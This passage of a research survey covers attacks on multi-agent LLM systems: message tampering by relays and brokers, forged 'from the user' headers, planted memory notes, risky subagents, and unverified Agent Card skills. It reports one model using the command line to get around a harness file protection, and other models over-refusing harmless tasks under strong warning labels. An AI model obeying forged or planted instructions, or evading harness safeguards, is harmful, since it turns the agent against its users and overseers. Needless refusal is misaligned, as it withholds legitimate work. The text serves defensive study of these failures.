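A larger model (Llama-3.1-70B) measured stealth by checking whether each message suited its sender and was relevant to the task, and whether it contained anything malicious or odd. A higher score means the model flagged fewer messages. The table gives the lowest and highest results across six kinds of task and three structures.

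| Attack | Success rate | Stealth score |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-round tampering | 71.8–95.3% | 67.5–82.6% |
| Agent-in-the-middle, specific result | 47.6–81.8% | 29.6–48.5% |
| Agent-in-the-middle, refusal | 62.2–84.6% | 12.1–31.9% |

The new attack succeeded more often than both versions of the older one in 16 of the 18 combinations. But the comparison favours the new attack, because its goal could be chosen to suit each task, whereas the older attack's goals were fixed. Yan and colleagues also averaged the older attack's results over its weak, medium and strong prompts, although its inventors had used the strong ones in their main tests.

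The advantage in stealth is convincingly large, but the stealth score depends on a single inspecting model. The results don't include that model's score for conversations nobody had tampered with, so it's unclear how many of its alarms were false. Removing training from the method lowered success on the most complex tasks from 90.2% to 31.9%. Removing the limit on changes to subject, verb and object hardly affected success but lowered the stealth score from 78.6% to 53.6%.

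An attacker targeting payments might not need many rounds. Changing "$80" to "$800" leaves nearly all of the message unchanged, so a monitor that looks for odd language would have little to detect.

### Who could be in the middle

Both studies assume that the attacker already has access to the messages, which is a big assumption when the agents run on one computer. As Yan and colleagues point out, frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly pass messages within the program itself, so an outsider would first have to break into the machine. When agents run on different servers, standard encryption keeps out someone who only taps the network. The more realistic attackers are systems and agents that have a legitimate reason to handle the messages.

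A message broker or gateway is a service that receives messages from many agents and forwards them. Encryption protects each connection separately, so a dishonest operator or an intruder could change messages while they are at the service. This attacker might well see the whole group's traffic, which is more than He, Lin and colleagues assumed an attacker could see. An agent that passes tasks from one agent to another could also change them.

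Attackers can also alter messages in shared memory, and Hossain and colleagues list memory stores among the channels that attackers target. If agents leave notes for each other in a database, anyone who can write to it can change a note before the recipient reads it. Wiz did this on Moltbook when it replaced the text of a live post.

An attacker who controls the computer an agent runs on can also change the agent's messages, but has little need to, since the agent's instructions and credentials are on the same machine.

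The best evidence about real intermediaries concerns messages between an agent and its model rather than between two agents. Many people send their model requests through a third-party relay to save money or get around regional restrictions. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of 25 popular interactive applications let users route requests this way. It also cites *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), which probed 428 of these relays. Nine inserted code into the model's responses, and 17 accessed credentials that the researchers had planted as bait.

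About 2% of the relays tested were caught inserting code. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) found no confirmed case in 1,686 relay responses to coding and set-up requests, which puts the rate in that sample below 0.18% with 95% confidence. These results are compatible because the second rate is per response rather than per relay, and a dishonest relay could leave most responses untouched. Active tampering does happen but seems to be uncommon.

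A relay in this position can edit the tool call in the model's response before the agent runs it, so it doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. In one set of tests by Luo and colleagues, this redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks while the user's own task still finished normally, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection.

### What a signature on the text detects

Suppose the shop's orchestrator sends this message through a broker: "Refund $80 for order 4417 to the original card once the carrier confirms the return." Before sending it, the orchestrator's harness computes a signature from the exact text and a private key that only the shop holds. The payments firm's harness checks the signature with the shop's public key.

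If the broker changes "$80" to "$800", the signature check fails, however natural the change looks, and the broker can't produce a new signature without the private key. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) altered a single byte in 900 copies of signed messages, and all 900 failed the check.

The payments firm must also know the shop's public key in advance and reject unsigned messages. Otherwise, the broker could remove the signature or substitute its own. Each message also needs a unique number, because a resent message still has a valid signature. Companies mostly have to make these arrangements themselves. According to Chen and colleagues, A2A supports signatures on Agent Cards but defines no field for them in messages. Louck and colleagues note that signatures are optional in ACP, another agent protocol.

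Chen and colleagues tested the effect of signing messages in a group of cooperating agents. An orchestrator turned a user's request into a list of requirements, two workers proposed settings, and a final agent combined them into a decision, such as who gets access to a system. Software then checked the decision against the list. An intermediary weakened or removed one requirement while the list was in transit. With Qwen3-8B, the final decision broke one of the user's requirements in 79.2% of 48 tasks when the list was unsigned, and in none when it was signed.

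But the signed system didn't complete any of these tasks either. It detected the forgery and stopped, so an attacker who only wanted to block the work would have succeeded.

Lun and colleagues propose a method that can still deliver the message and needs no keys. The sender transmits the same message over several routes, and the receiver accepts a version only if more than half of the routes agree on it. This works as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the routes, so five routes can tolerate two bad ones. The routes must be independent, since five routes through one provider fail together. The experiments didn't test that condition because they ran every route over the same service. Lun and colleagues recommend signatures wherever the companies already have a system for managing keys.

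Using a second model as a checker is a less reliable defence. In the replication of the agent-in-the-middle attack, a model acting as judge stopped nearly all attacks but in some set-ups blocked more than 40% of honest messages. In Chen and colleagues' test with gpt-oss-20b, the group broke a requirement in 83.3% of tasks, with or without a second model checking its decision. The checker compared the decision with the forged requirement, and the two matched.

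### When the intermediary is supposed to rewrite

A signature on the text is useful only if the text should arrive unchanged. Some intermediate agents are meant to change it, for example by summarizing a long exchange for the next agent. Suppose a coordinating agent shortens the shop's message to "Refund $80 for order 4417." The summary leaves out the card and the condition about the return, so the payments agent might pay immediately or send the money to a different account.

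The shop's signature doesn't match the coordinator's summary, and it wouldn't match even a perfect one. If the payments firm required a match, it would have to reject everything the coordinator wrote, so the coordinator signs its own version. That signature is valid and shows that the coordinator wrote those words, but it would be just as valid if the coordinator had written "$800" or rewritten an approval.

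The coordinator could attach the shop's signed original. Software can verify that the original is genuine, but another language model would usually have to judge whether the summary means the same thing.

Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by signing each requirement as an exact quotation with a condition that software can check. An honest relay that had to shorten the handoff damaged the signed list in only 2.1% of cases, and the system rejected those. When the handoff was ordinary prose with no such check, shortening it raised the share of decisions that broke a requirement from 62.5% to 75%, even with no attacker.

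A message can also be wrong before anyone signs it. In a further test, the researchers added one line to the user's request. The line withdrew a requirement, changed it, or told the orchestrator to leave it out. The orchestrator built its list from the altered request, and the harness signed that list. The share of decisions that broke one of the user's real requirements rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. All of these bad decisions came from a list that was already wrong when the harness signed it.

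Automatic checks before signing blocked all the bad decisions in this test, but also refused between 11% and 46% of honest requests. The researchers wrote some of the rules while looking at the attack's wording, so attacks worded differently might get through.

A relay between an agent and its model can exploit the same gap. If the shop's model writes "$80" and the relay changes it to "$800", the orchestrator's harness will sign the wrong amount without detecting the change. Luo and colleagues propose that the model's provider sign the parts of a response that trigger actions before the relay receives them. Their scheme allows harmless formatting changes, which honest relays often make. In tests, it rejected every altered response and accepted every genuine one. The scheme needs the provider's cooperation, and a response based on a forged order would still get a valid signature.

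## Labels that tell a model who sent a message

Besides checking signatures, a harness can show the model a line above each message naming the sender. An attacker can write such a line too. Han tested the effects of harness labels on incoming A2A messages, and of messages that open with a false claim to be from the user.

### One attack, two labels and a forged header

Han's attacking agent, which had a valid A2A credential, first asked the target to create and register a new tool, which it described as a routine maintenance aid. It then asked the target to use the tool, which would fetch commands from the attacker's machine, run them and return the results. The aim was to steal a made-up confidential file.

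Each run had one of four outcomes: the model refused, it carried out only part of the request, it did everything asked but the harness blocked the result (for example, through a list of protected files), or the file reached the attacker. Han mainly reports the last three together, as the share of runs in which the model at least partly went along with the request. That suits a test of labels, because a label can affect the model's behavior but not the harness's blocks.

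The weak label was a single line saying that the message had arrived over A2A. The strong label, which hermes-agent already used, named the remote agent, called its message untrusted, and told the model not to follow instructions embedded in it or reveal secrets. A passage in the system prompt repeated the warning. Han copied both labels into OpenClaw and Claude Code.

In half of the main runs, the attacker's text began with a forged one-line header stating that the message came directly from the user. The harness's own label stayed above it, so the model read two conflicting statements about the sender.

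Han ran each of the four combinations 20 times on every pairing of three harnesses with five Chinese models, for a total of 1,200 runs. Claude Code was one of the harnesses, but no run used a Claude model. Another 320 runs tested memory. The 800 controls were 200 runs without a label, 120 that compared the weak label with no label on a single day, and 480 harmless tasks.

The table shows how often the model went along with the attack, with 100 runs behind each figure.

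| Harness | No label | Weak label | Weak label, forged header | Strong label | Strong label, forged header |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| hermes-agent | not tested | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |

Without forgery, the strong label cut the rate by 56 percentage points on OpenClaw and 61 on Claude Code. The weak label's reductions were between a quarter and a half as large.

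The exact sizes of the labels' effects are doubtful because Han ran the unlabelled tests on different days from the others. An earlier unlabelled test on OpenClaw, in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, gave 61% instead of 84%, and Han couldn't establish why the figure changed. That 23-point change is larger than the weak label's effect on OpenClaw, though much smaller than the strong label's. In the single-day comparison, the weak label lowered the rate by 10 points on OpenClaw and 17 on Claude Code, but with 30 runs per condition, either difference could be chance.

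The strong label also told the model to be suspicious, in addition to identifying the sender. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* replaced hermes-agent's warning with a neutral sentence that still named the remote agent. The model deepseek-v4-pro refused in all 20 runs with the warning, but the attack fully succeeded in 60% of runs without it. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the warning rather than from identifying the sender. However, the neutral sentence also called the message routine, which may have reassured the model.

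### How much the forgery helped

Han measures the effect of forgery with an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of runs in which a model goes along divided by the number in which it refuses. Over all three harnesses, the forged header multiplied the odds by 1.4 under the weak label (from 183/117 to 206/94) and by 2.2 under the strong label (from 75/225 to 127/173), so by this measure it helped the attacker more against the strong label.

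After adjusting for differences between harnesses and models, Han estimates that the second multiplier was 2.10 times the first. If the forgery worked equally well against both labels, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.022). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.11 to 3.98, so the extra boost could be slight or very large. Even with a forged header beneath it, the strong label did better overall (42%) than the weak label without one (61%), where lower is better.

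The effect varied widely between harnesses. With deepseek-v4-pro and the strong label, the forged header raised the rate from 10% to 85% on Claude Code, but on OpenClaw the rate fell from 10% to 5%. The cause is unclear because the three harnesses place the warning in different parts of the context and wrap messages differently. The strong label also had a flaw on OpenClaw, where the software didn't pass on the sender's name, so the label described the sender as a remote agent called "user". A further claim to be the user might add little after that, but this can't fully explain the result, because the same header did raise the rate on OpenClaw under the weak label.

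Han attributes the forgery's success to the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied. But some models resist forged claims well. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tried the standard AgentDojo attack, in which a friend's payment carries a note claiming to be from the user. None of the models tested followed the note, although they did act on other planted text. That attack has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained their models to recognise it. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), text with fake role markers diverted GPT-4.1 mini from its task in 96% of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

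Han's study has one author and tested only one fixed attack, which never adapted to a refusal. The request was also dangerous no matter who sent it, so the strong label may have worked partly by making the model examine the content more closely. The label might be less effective against an ordinary-looking refund request.

As Han states, the study does not measure cryptographic authentication. The experiments changed only the text around the message, so the results don't extend to signed messages or to identities that software has verified.

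### What the agent remembers

An agent's memory of an earlier request had more influence than any label. Han placed a short note in the target agent's memory, written as if the agent had recorded it. The note described the agent receiving the same request before and either refusing it or complying without trouble, depending on the version. All runs used deepseek-v4-pro, with four combinations of harness, label and header.

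With no note in its memory, the model went along with the attack in 40% of runs. A note recording an earlier refusal lowered this to 6%, and a note recording earlier compliance raised it to 81%. With both notes, the rate was 41% or 44%, depending on which came first, a difference small enough to be chance. On Claude Code with the strong label and no forgery, the compliance note raised the rate from 10% to 80%. With the forged header, the refusal note lowered it from 85% to 5%.

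This doesn't show that models generally trust memory more than labels. The notes described the tool the attacker was asking about, so they gave far more specific guidance than a general warning. Han also chose some combinations for their unusually high or low starting rates and didn't rerun them, so part of the change could be a drift back towards the average, though that could hardly account for a jump from 10% to 80%.

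Han wrote the notes directly into memory, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker could plant one. An attacker may not need to, because an agent that obeys an impostor once and records the job as completed has written the note itself. The next attempt should then be easier.

Harmless work can have a similar effect. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found that agents carry lessons from ordinary sessions into situations where they no longer apply. For example, a user who lets an agent skip confirmation during a routine clean-up hasn't approved unchecked changes to payment settings. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that even within one session, a correct decision on one item makes a violation on a similar item more likely. A payments agent that remembers many genuine refunds for the shop might examine the next request less closely. *MemEvoBench*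 (2026) describes how agents can underestimate the danger of risky behaviour when their memories contain only its successes.

Warning labels can also help. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, hermes-agent let the attack through in 35% of runs when its memory included an earlier success, and marking that memory as unverified history brought refusals back to 100%. But these labels only help if agents keep them, and Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that agents often drop the word "unverified" when they summarise a message or save it to memory.

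Controlling what enters the context is more reliable than labelling it. In a small pilot, *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gave a model source-labelled records and then added five summaries that contradicted them. Despite the labels, correct answers fell from 45 to 32 out of 64. When software kept the summaries out, the score stayed at 45. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) explains why such rules should be enforced outside the model: a model can't tell from the contents of its memory whether a claim of authority in it is genuine.

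### The cost to honest requests

Han also sent harmless tasks from one agent to another, with either the strong label or no label. The tasks were to summarise a public file and to register a simple calculator as a new tool. On OpenClaw, the target completed all 240 runs, and the label only made them somewhat slower.

On Claude Code, the label did more harm. Without the label, glm-5.3 completed every summary, but with it, only 75%. On the calculator, glm-5.3 completed every run without the label and refused every run with it. The completion rate of deepseek-v4-pro fell from 95% to 15%, mostly because the harness's protection for sensitive files stopped it. MiniMax-M3 still completed every run, but in several it used the command line to get around that protection.

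Some of these refusals are defensible, since registering a tool for an untrusted stranger is risky and closely resembles the attack. But if the payments agent's harness labels every other firm's agent as untrusted and forbids following their instructions, the payments agent must either break that rule or stop paying refunds. The shop's genuine request and a forged one also get the same label, so the label can make the agent warier without helping it tell them apart.

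Attackers can exploit an agent's extra caution. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false compliance warnings in material that agents had to read. With an ordinary prompt, the warnings stopped Gemini 3 Flash from completing legitimate work in 9.8% of 51 tasks. When the prompt told it to put caution first, the share rose to 86.3%. A forged order to suspend refunds could exploit this caution in the same way.

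### Other tests of source labels

Agents often need to judge a statement rather than a command, and labels have had less effect there. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models enough evidence to answer a question, then added another agent's message, which could be right or wrong. With the message, the models gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions they could answer correctly without it. In about 90% of the cases the researchers could trace, the other agent's answer was wrong. The models' error rate didn't measurably change whether the message was presented as a teammate's, as the output of an unverified tool or with no source. Telling the models to prioritize the evidence didn't help either.

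The sender's rank made little difference in *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in simulated companies. Reviewing agents received the same wrong conclusion from a vice-president, a senior lawyer, an intern or an unlabelled agent. The outcomes depended instead on whether the reviewer had access to the evidence. Titles did have an effect in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), which found that models revised their answers more for human experts than for other language models.

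Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, isolated the label's effect most cleanly. They gave five open-weight models 450 tasks, such as choosing a tool or a recipient, and added a statement pointing to the wrong choice. They changed only the words marking the statement's source as trusted or untrusted. The models chose wrongly 6.7% of the time without the statement, 12.2% when it was marked trusted and 9.5% when it was marked untrusted. The increase in errors was therefore about half as large with the untrusted mark as with the trusted one. In these tests the models also had a written policy on which sources to use. Without that policy, the error rate for untrusted statements was 14.9%.

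A label can even make a model less careful with personal data. In *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), models took less care when told they were talking to an AI agent than when told they were talking to a human. They also took less care when the human was described as an engineer in a data-processing workflow, so the technical setting may matter as much as whether the other party is an AI.

Marking text as untrusted has had mixed results against prompt injection. *AgentShield* (2026) tested a defence that puts tool output between markers and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside. The defence helped one of four models, and attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded slightly more often with it than without it. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tried presenting untrusted text as a tool result and concluded this isn't a dependable safeguard.

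*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal reason for these uneven results. If a harness marks or re-encodes untrusted texts so that different texts stay different, then for any model that obeys the unmarked text, there is a possible model that responds to the marked version in the same way. Marking is therefore secure only if the model in use disregards marked instructions, which the harness can't guarantee.

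Labels matter less when the agent can check a message against a more reliable source. Xiao tagged each source with a level of trust and told the agents to compare any warning with the official records before holding back. In 15 document tasks, forging the tags changed little. GPT-5.4 wrongly held back in 27% of tasks with genuine tags and 20% with forged ones, Gemini's rate rose from 0% to 7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never wrongly held back in either case. The method was less dependable in publishing tasks, where forged tags raised Gemini's rate from 25% to 38%. When the attacker could alter the official records, all three models held back in at least 93% of the document tasks, as the altered records required.

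## Displayed model names and the choice of which subagent to trust

The labels in Han's tests described the agent giving an order. An orchestrator also sees labels on the subagents that take its orders, such as each one's model, price tier, or developer. It may rely on these labels when deciding which subagents can change files and which can only read them. If a label is false, or true but irrelevant, the orchestrator can give the wrong subagent permission to change files.

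### Four subagents, one of them risky

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, built a benchmark called TRUSTFORK to measure this. In each task, an orchestrator handles a user's request through four subagents, A to D. It can't change files itself, so it must choose a subagent to make each change. Three subagents work for the user, while the fourth has a private instruction to ignore risks, pursue an attacker's goal or seek more control. The danger itself comes from something in the task, such as a malicious add-on or a web page with planted commands.

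The researchers prepared seven versions of the list of subagents. One hides all identities. The others show model names, price tiers ("frontier" or "efficient") or family relations (whether a subagent's model comes from the same series as the orchestrator's). These labels are either truthful or switched, and switching them doesn't change the underlying models.

They combined these seven lists with three harmful instructions and three rules on how many subagents to consult (at least one, exactly two, or all four). That gives 63 tasks for each of 30 risk scenarios, or 1,890 in total. Sixteen systems attempted every task. Each system paired an orchestrator model with OpenClaw or one of two coding harnesses, OpenCode and Pi. Of 30,240 runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning the orchestrator consulted the required number of subagents.

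### One request to free disk space

In one run, a user wanted to free some disk space with an installed cache cleaner, whose script contained a command to delete every folder named "cache". The orchestrator ran GLM-5.2. In the list of subagents, Subagent A appeared to run a model from outside the GLM family but actually ran GLM-4.7, while the other three appeared to run GLM models but actually ran models from other companies.

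The orchestrator first asked A to inspect the cleaner without deleting anything. A read the script, including a comment describing its "safe" clean-up as dangerous, but gave no warning and estimated that about 330 MB could be deleted. The orchestrator then told B to do the cleaning, and B deleted files from several cache and log folders. C checked the result only after the deletion and found the protected folders intact. The orchestrator reported success, although the malicious cleaner was still installed.

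Mao and colleagues read this as extra trust in an apparent relative, since B could delete files while the real relative could only inspect them. But this was a single run, and showing that labels matter requires comparing many. Having one agent inspect files before another deletes them is a normal way to divide the work. A had also missed the danger, so the run might have gone no better with A in charge.

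### When another subagent disagrees

TRUSTFORK's main measure is how often the orchestrator adopted the risky subagent's advice, or let that subagent act on it, in runs where another subagent's evidence contradicted the advice. Across the 16 systems, this rate averaged 72.0% and ranged from 48.0% to 100%.

Such contradictions were fairly uncommon. Mao and colleagues classify 760 of the 27,826 runs as cases in which a subagent kept its authority after being contradicted. That is fewer than 50 per system on average, so the rates for individual systems may be based on few cases. In the eight OpenCode systems, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any subagent's response when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult. When it had to consult all four, the figure was still 48.8%.

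The measure is also a poor predictor of damage. Kimi-K3 followed contradicted advice in 92.0% of these cases but had the lowest final-harm score of any system, at 12.6. This score runs from 0 to 100, where 20 means the run avoided the danger and ended safely, and 100 means severe, lasting damage.

Consulting all four subagents cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5% among OpenCode tasks with at least one unsafe response. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only five percentage points, partly because the extra subagents added both support for the risky advice and objections to it. When a subagent recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

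When the orchestrator had consulted all four subagents and had contradicting evidence, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if it changed course before the first action and in 56.5% if it did so later. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases.

### What a switched label changes

The OpenCode orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with truthful family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The effect on later decisions was smaller. The risky response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Reversing the price tiers raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator consulted the risky subagent first from 12.3% to 33.9%.

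The near-tripling may not be due to the labels alone. TRUSTFORK uses four line-ups of models but assigns only one to each of the 63 tasks in a scenario. Tasks with truthful labels can therefore use different models from tasks with reversed labels, as they do in the side-by-side examples that Mao and colleagues print. The figures are also hard to reconcile. With truthful family labels, the risky subagent received work in 62.3% of tasks, but the orchestrator supposedly obtained its response in only 25.9%. The two percentages must be based on different tasks or definitions.

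Experiments that control the labels more tightly do provide evidence of an effect. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of 9 to 25 agents agree on a leader or on a member to remove. When the agents could see each other's model family, they split into blocs along those labels. They also did so when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, but not when there were no labels. Visible labels lowered the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%.

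Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven peers agreed on. The models switched to it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. For model families alone, the increase for the model's own group wasn't statistically significant. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these effects, so the effects may be weaker in orchestrators that reason before they delegate.

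*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that agents trusted strangers who carried their own group's label, but gave priority to an individual's reputation when the model could keep track of it. TRUSTFORK's orchestrators start each task with little experience of individual agents, so labels may influence them more.

### Hiding identities, proving them or checking first

Mao and colleagues tested three remedies in all three harnesses, using Minimax-M3 as the only orchestrator model.

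The first remedy is to hide which model runs each subagent. Software replaces each subagent's description with a letter and deletes the names of models, model families, tiers and companies from everything the orchestrator reads. The software keeps a record of which model each letter stands for.

Attestation proves that the subagents' model identities are genuine. Before the orchestrator chooses a subagent, software compares each one's model with a trusted list, rejects any mismatch and publishes a statement of the model's true identity. It repeats the comparison whenever a subagent calls its model.

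Under the third remedy, the harness blocks a subagent from changing anything until the subagent has completed a read-only check of the evidence. Each change requires a new check.

The researchers scored each remedy on eight measures in each harness, which makes 24 comparisons. Higher scores are worse.

| Remedy | Measures improved, of 24 | Final harm, OpenCode | Final harm, OpenClaw | Final harm, Pi |
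|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hiding identities | 20 | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Proving identities | 11 | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Checking before acting | 14 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding identities gave the most consistent improvement. The failure score for noticing the danger fell the most, by 6 to 9 points in every harness. But final harm rose slightly in OpenCode and Pi, so better decisions along the way didn't reliably produce a safer result.

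It's also unclear how much of the gain came from removing a bias. The one measure of the eight that scores how far authority departs from the evidence was already close to zero and hardly changed when the names were hidden (from 4.7 to 4.6 in OpenCode, for example). In OpenClaw, the orchestrator made 4.0 calls to subagents per task with hidden names and 2.5 with displayed names, so some of the improvement there may come from more consultation.

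Proving identities raised final harm in all three harnesses, by 6.5 points in OpenCode, 2.8 in Pi and 0.2 in OpenClaw, though the OpenClaw increase is too small to mean much. Results on the other measures were mixed. In Pi, six of the eight improved.

Checking first improved six of eight measures in OpenCode and Pi but only two in OpenClaw, and it lowered final harm only in OpenCode, by 0.3 points. Mao and colleagues attribute the poor result in OpenClaw to missing evidence. Across all the models tested, the orchestrator received a safer response in only 20.0% of tasks in OpenClaw, compared with 51.3% in Pi and 65.6% in OpenCode. The subagent that would make the change also carries out the check, so a risky subagent could read a file, satisfy the rule and go ahead. The checks also raised the average time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds, while hiding names raised it to 270.

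These differences should be read cautiously because the comparison gives no margins of error. In Pi, final harm rose under all three remedies, which could mean that the score without a remedy was low by chance. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the runs. On a sample of 96 runs, its final-harm scores agreed with those of human experts at 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is good, but the scores are not precise enough to settle differences of a point or two. When judging the orchestrator's decisions, the model was given the same identity labels as the orchestrator, so hiding the names could have changed the model's scores as well as the orchestrator's behaviour.

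TRUSTFORK puts exactly one risky subagent in every task, so it can compare remedies under that condition but can't show how often orchestrators encounter such a subagent in normal use. The remedies might also work differently with another orchestrator model.

### Why proof of identity can make things worse

Attestation in TRUSTFORK proves which model a subagent runs on, but it doesn't cover the subagent's prompt, which is where the harmful instruction is. Two subagents running the same genuine model will both pass, even if one has a harmful prompt.

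Suppose one of four subagents is risky and the attacker chose it without regard to its model. The chance that subagent B is the risky one is 25%. If every subagent passes attestation, risky or not, Bayes' rule gives the chance after B's proof:

P(risky | proof) = P(proof | risky) × P(risky) / P(proof) = (1 × 0.25) / 1 = 0.25

The orchestrator has learned nothing about B's goal from the proof. If it now gives B more work or checks B less closely, the risk of harm goes up even though every label is true. Han's attacker exploited a similar gap by making a dishonest request while holding a valid credential.

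Mao and colleagues explain this by suggesting that proof makes the label more credible, but they didn't measure credibility separately. Soffer and colleagues provide some indirect support. When they described the seven wrong peers as "safety-aligned", without verification, the models adopted the wrong answer 19.6% of the time instead of 13.3%. This suggests that a reassuring credential can make a model less critical, although those models were answering test questions, not assigning work.

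Proof of identity still helps against an attacker who passes off one model as another, but it would be more useful if it also covered something relevant to trusting a subagent, such as its quality. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) describes a simulation of ten subagents, three of which exaggerated their quality. Choosing the subagent with the highest claimed quality scored 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, worse than choosing at random (0.68). Choosing by verified quality scored 0.95, but the simulation supplied the true quality, so that method could hardly fail. In a small test with real Claude models, choosing by verified quality did no better than choosing at random. Even reliable proof of quality would leave the subagent's goal unknown, and a highly capable subagent may carry out a harmful instruction effectively.

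Hiding names avoids the false reassurance. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, show why with a simple model of two agents that disagree. They compare an agent's tendency to adopt its peer's answer with its tendency to keep its own:

difference = [(*b*<sub>peer</sub> − *b*<sub>self</sub>) + (*w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>self</sub>)] / *T*

Here *b* is how strongly the agent already believed each answer, *w* is the extra weight it gives an answer because of who gave it, and *T* is the total weight of its beliefs after the update. If the agent can't tell which answer is its own, it has no basis for weighting them differently, so the second bracket becomes zero. In one test with Qwen2.5-32B, removing the markers cut the difference from 0.608 to 0.024. The agent then treats the two answers more evenly, but this doesn't make either answer correct.

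An orchestrator that can't see model names can't pick a stronger model for a difficult step. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest hiding the names from the cooperating agents while the orchestrator keeps them for assigning work. Judging by TRUSTFORK's results, this is risky if the orchestrator is itself a language model. It might be safer for ordinary software to match models to tasks by cost and measured ability, and to show the orchestrator only letters in place of names.

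### The same preference in web search

Agents also favour familiar names when they choose information or products. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Ten models preferred Booking.com, for example, while half avoided Expedia.

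This preference could outweigh quality. In pairs where one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one, it chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a preferred source and the better one came from an avoided source. With the sources reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. When the researchers swapped the source names on otherwise unchanged items, agents selected items more often under the preferred name in every model and domain, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points.

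Models seem to have this preference partly because they use the name to infer missing information. When a product page gave no price, some agents reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested, but telling the models that the source had nothing to do with price barely changed it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, likewise found that telling models not to favour any news source had little effect. They also warn that models tend to treat a web address as belonging to a brand when it resembles the brand's name, which would help an impostor with a lookalike address.

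Song and colleagues produced such a preference through training. They invented shop names and attached one to the better product in 80% of the training examples. After training, three small models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. No preference appeared when the name went with the better product only half the time. A model may therefore learn to trust a name because it predicted the better product during training. An orchestrator could have learned to trust certain model names in the same way, and an attacker who controls the label could exploit that.

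## False skills and credentials in the descriptions agents publish

The orchestrators in TRUSTFORK chose from a fixed list of subagents, whose model names were sometimes misleading. An orchestrator that uses A2A to look for agents outside its company has even less information. It can find agents that its company has never dealt with, and at first it has only what their publishers wrote in their Agent Cards.

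### How an orchestrator chooses from Agent Cards

Suppose the shop wants a new agent to handle refunds. Its orchestrator needs web addresses, which may come from a registry or the shop's own settings. A2A also gives cards a standard location on a publisher's website, so the orchestrator can find a card with just the domain name.

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) describe how the orchestrator next downloads the cards and places their free text in the model's context. The model compares the stated skills with the task and picks an agent. The orchestrator then sends the task to the address on the chosen card, using the login method listed there. All of this can happen without a person reading the card.

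Version 1.0 of A2A defines 14 fields for an agent's card, eight of them required. The table shows a shortened card for an invented company, QuickRefund. Anyone with a web domain can publish a card like this and write whatever they like in every field. Signing the card is optional. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key published the card and that nobody has changed it since.

| Field | Example | Free text for the model? | Unproved even with a valid signature |
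|---|---|---|---|
| Name | QuickRefund Agent | Yes | That this is the agent the shop has heard of |
| Provider | QuickRefund Ltd | Yes | That the signing key belongs to this company |
| Description | Handles refunds for online shops | Yes | That the description is accurate |
| Skills | Returns money to the original card | Yes | That the agent can do this, and will |
| Interfaces | Web address that receives tasks | No | What happens to data sent there |
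| Security schemes | Access token | No | That the agent will keep the token safe |

### A signed card with an invented skill

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, looked for attacks that remain possible when everyone follows the A2A specification and switches on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. One of their main findings is that a signature identifies a card's publisher but doesn't show that the advertised skills are real, which the protocol has no way to verify.

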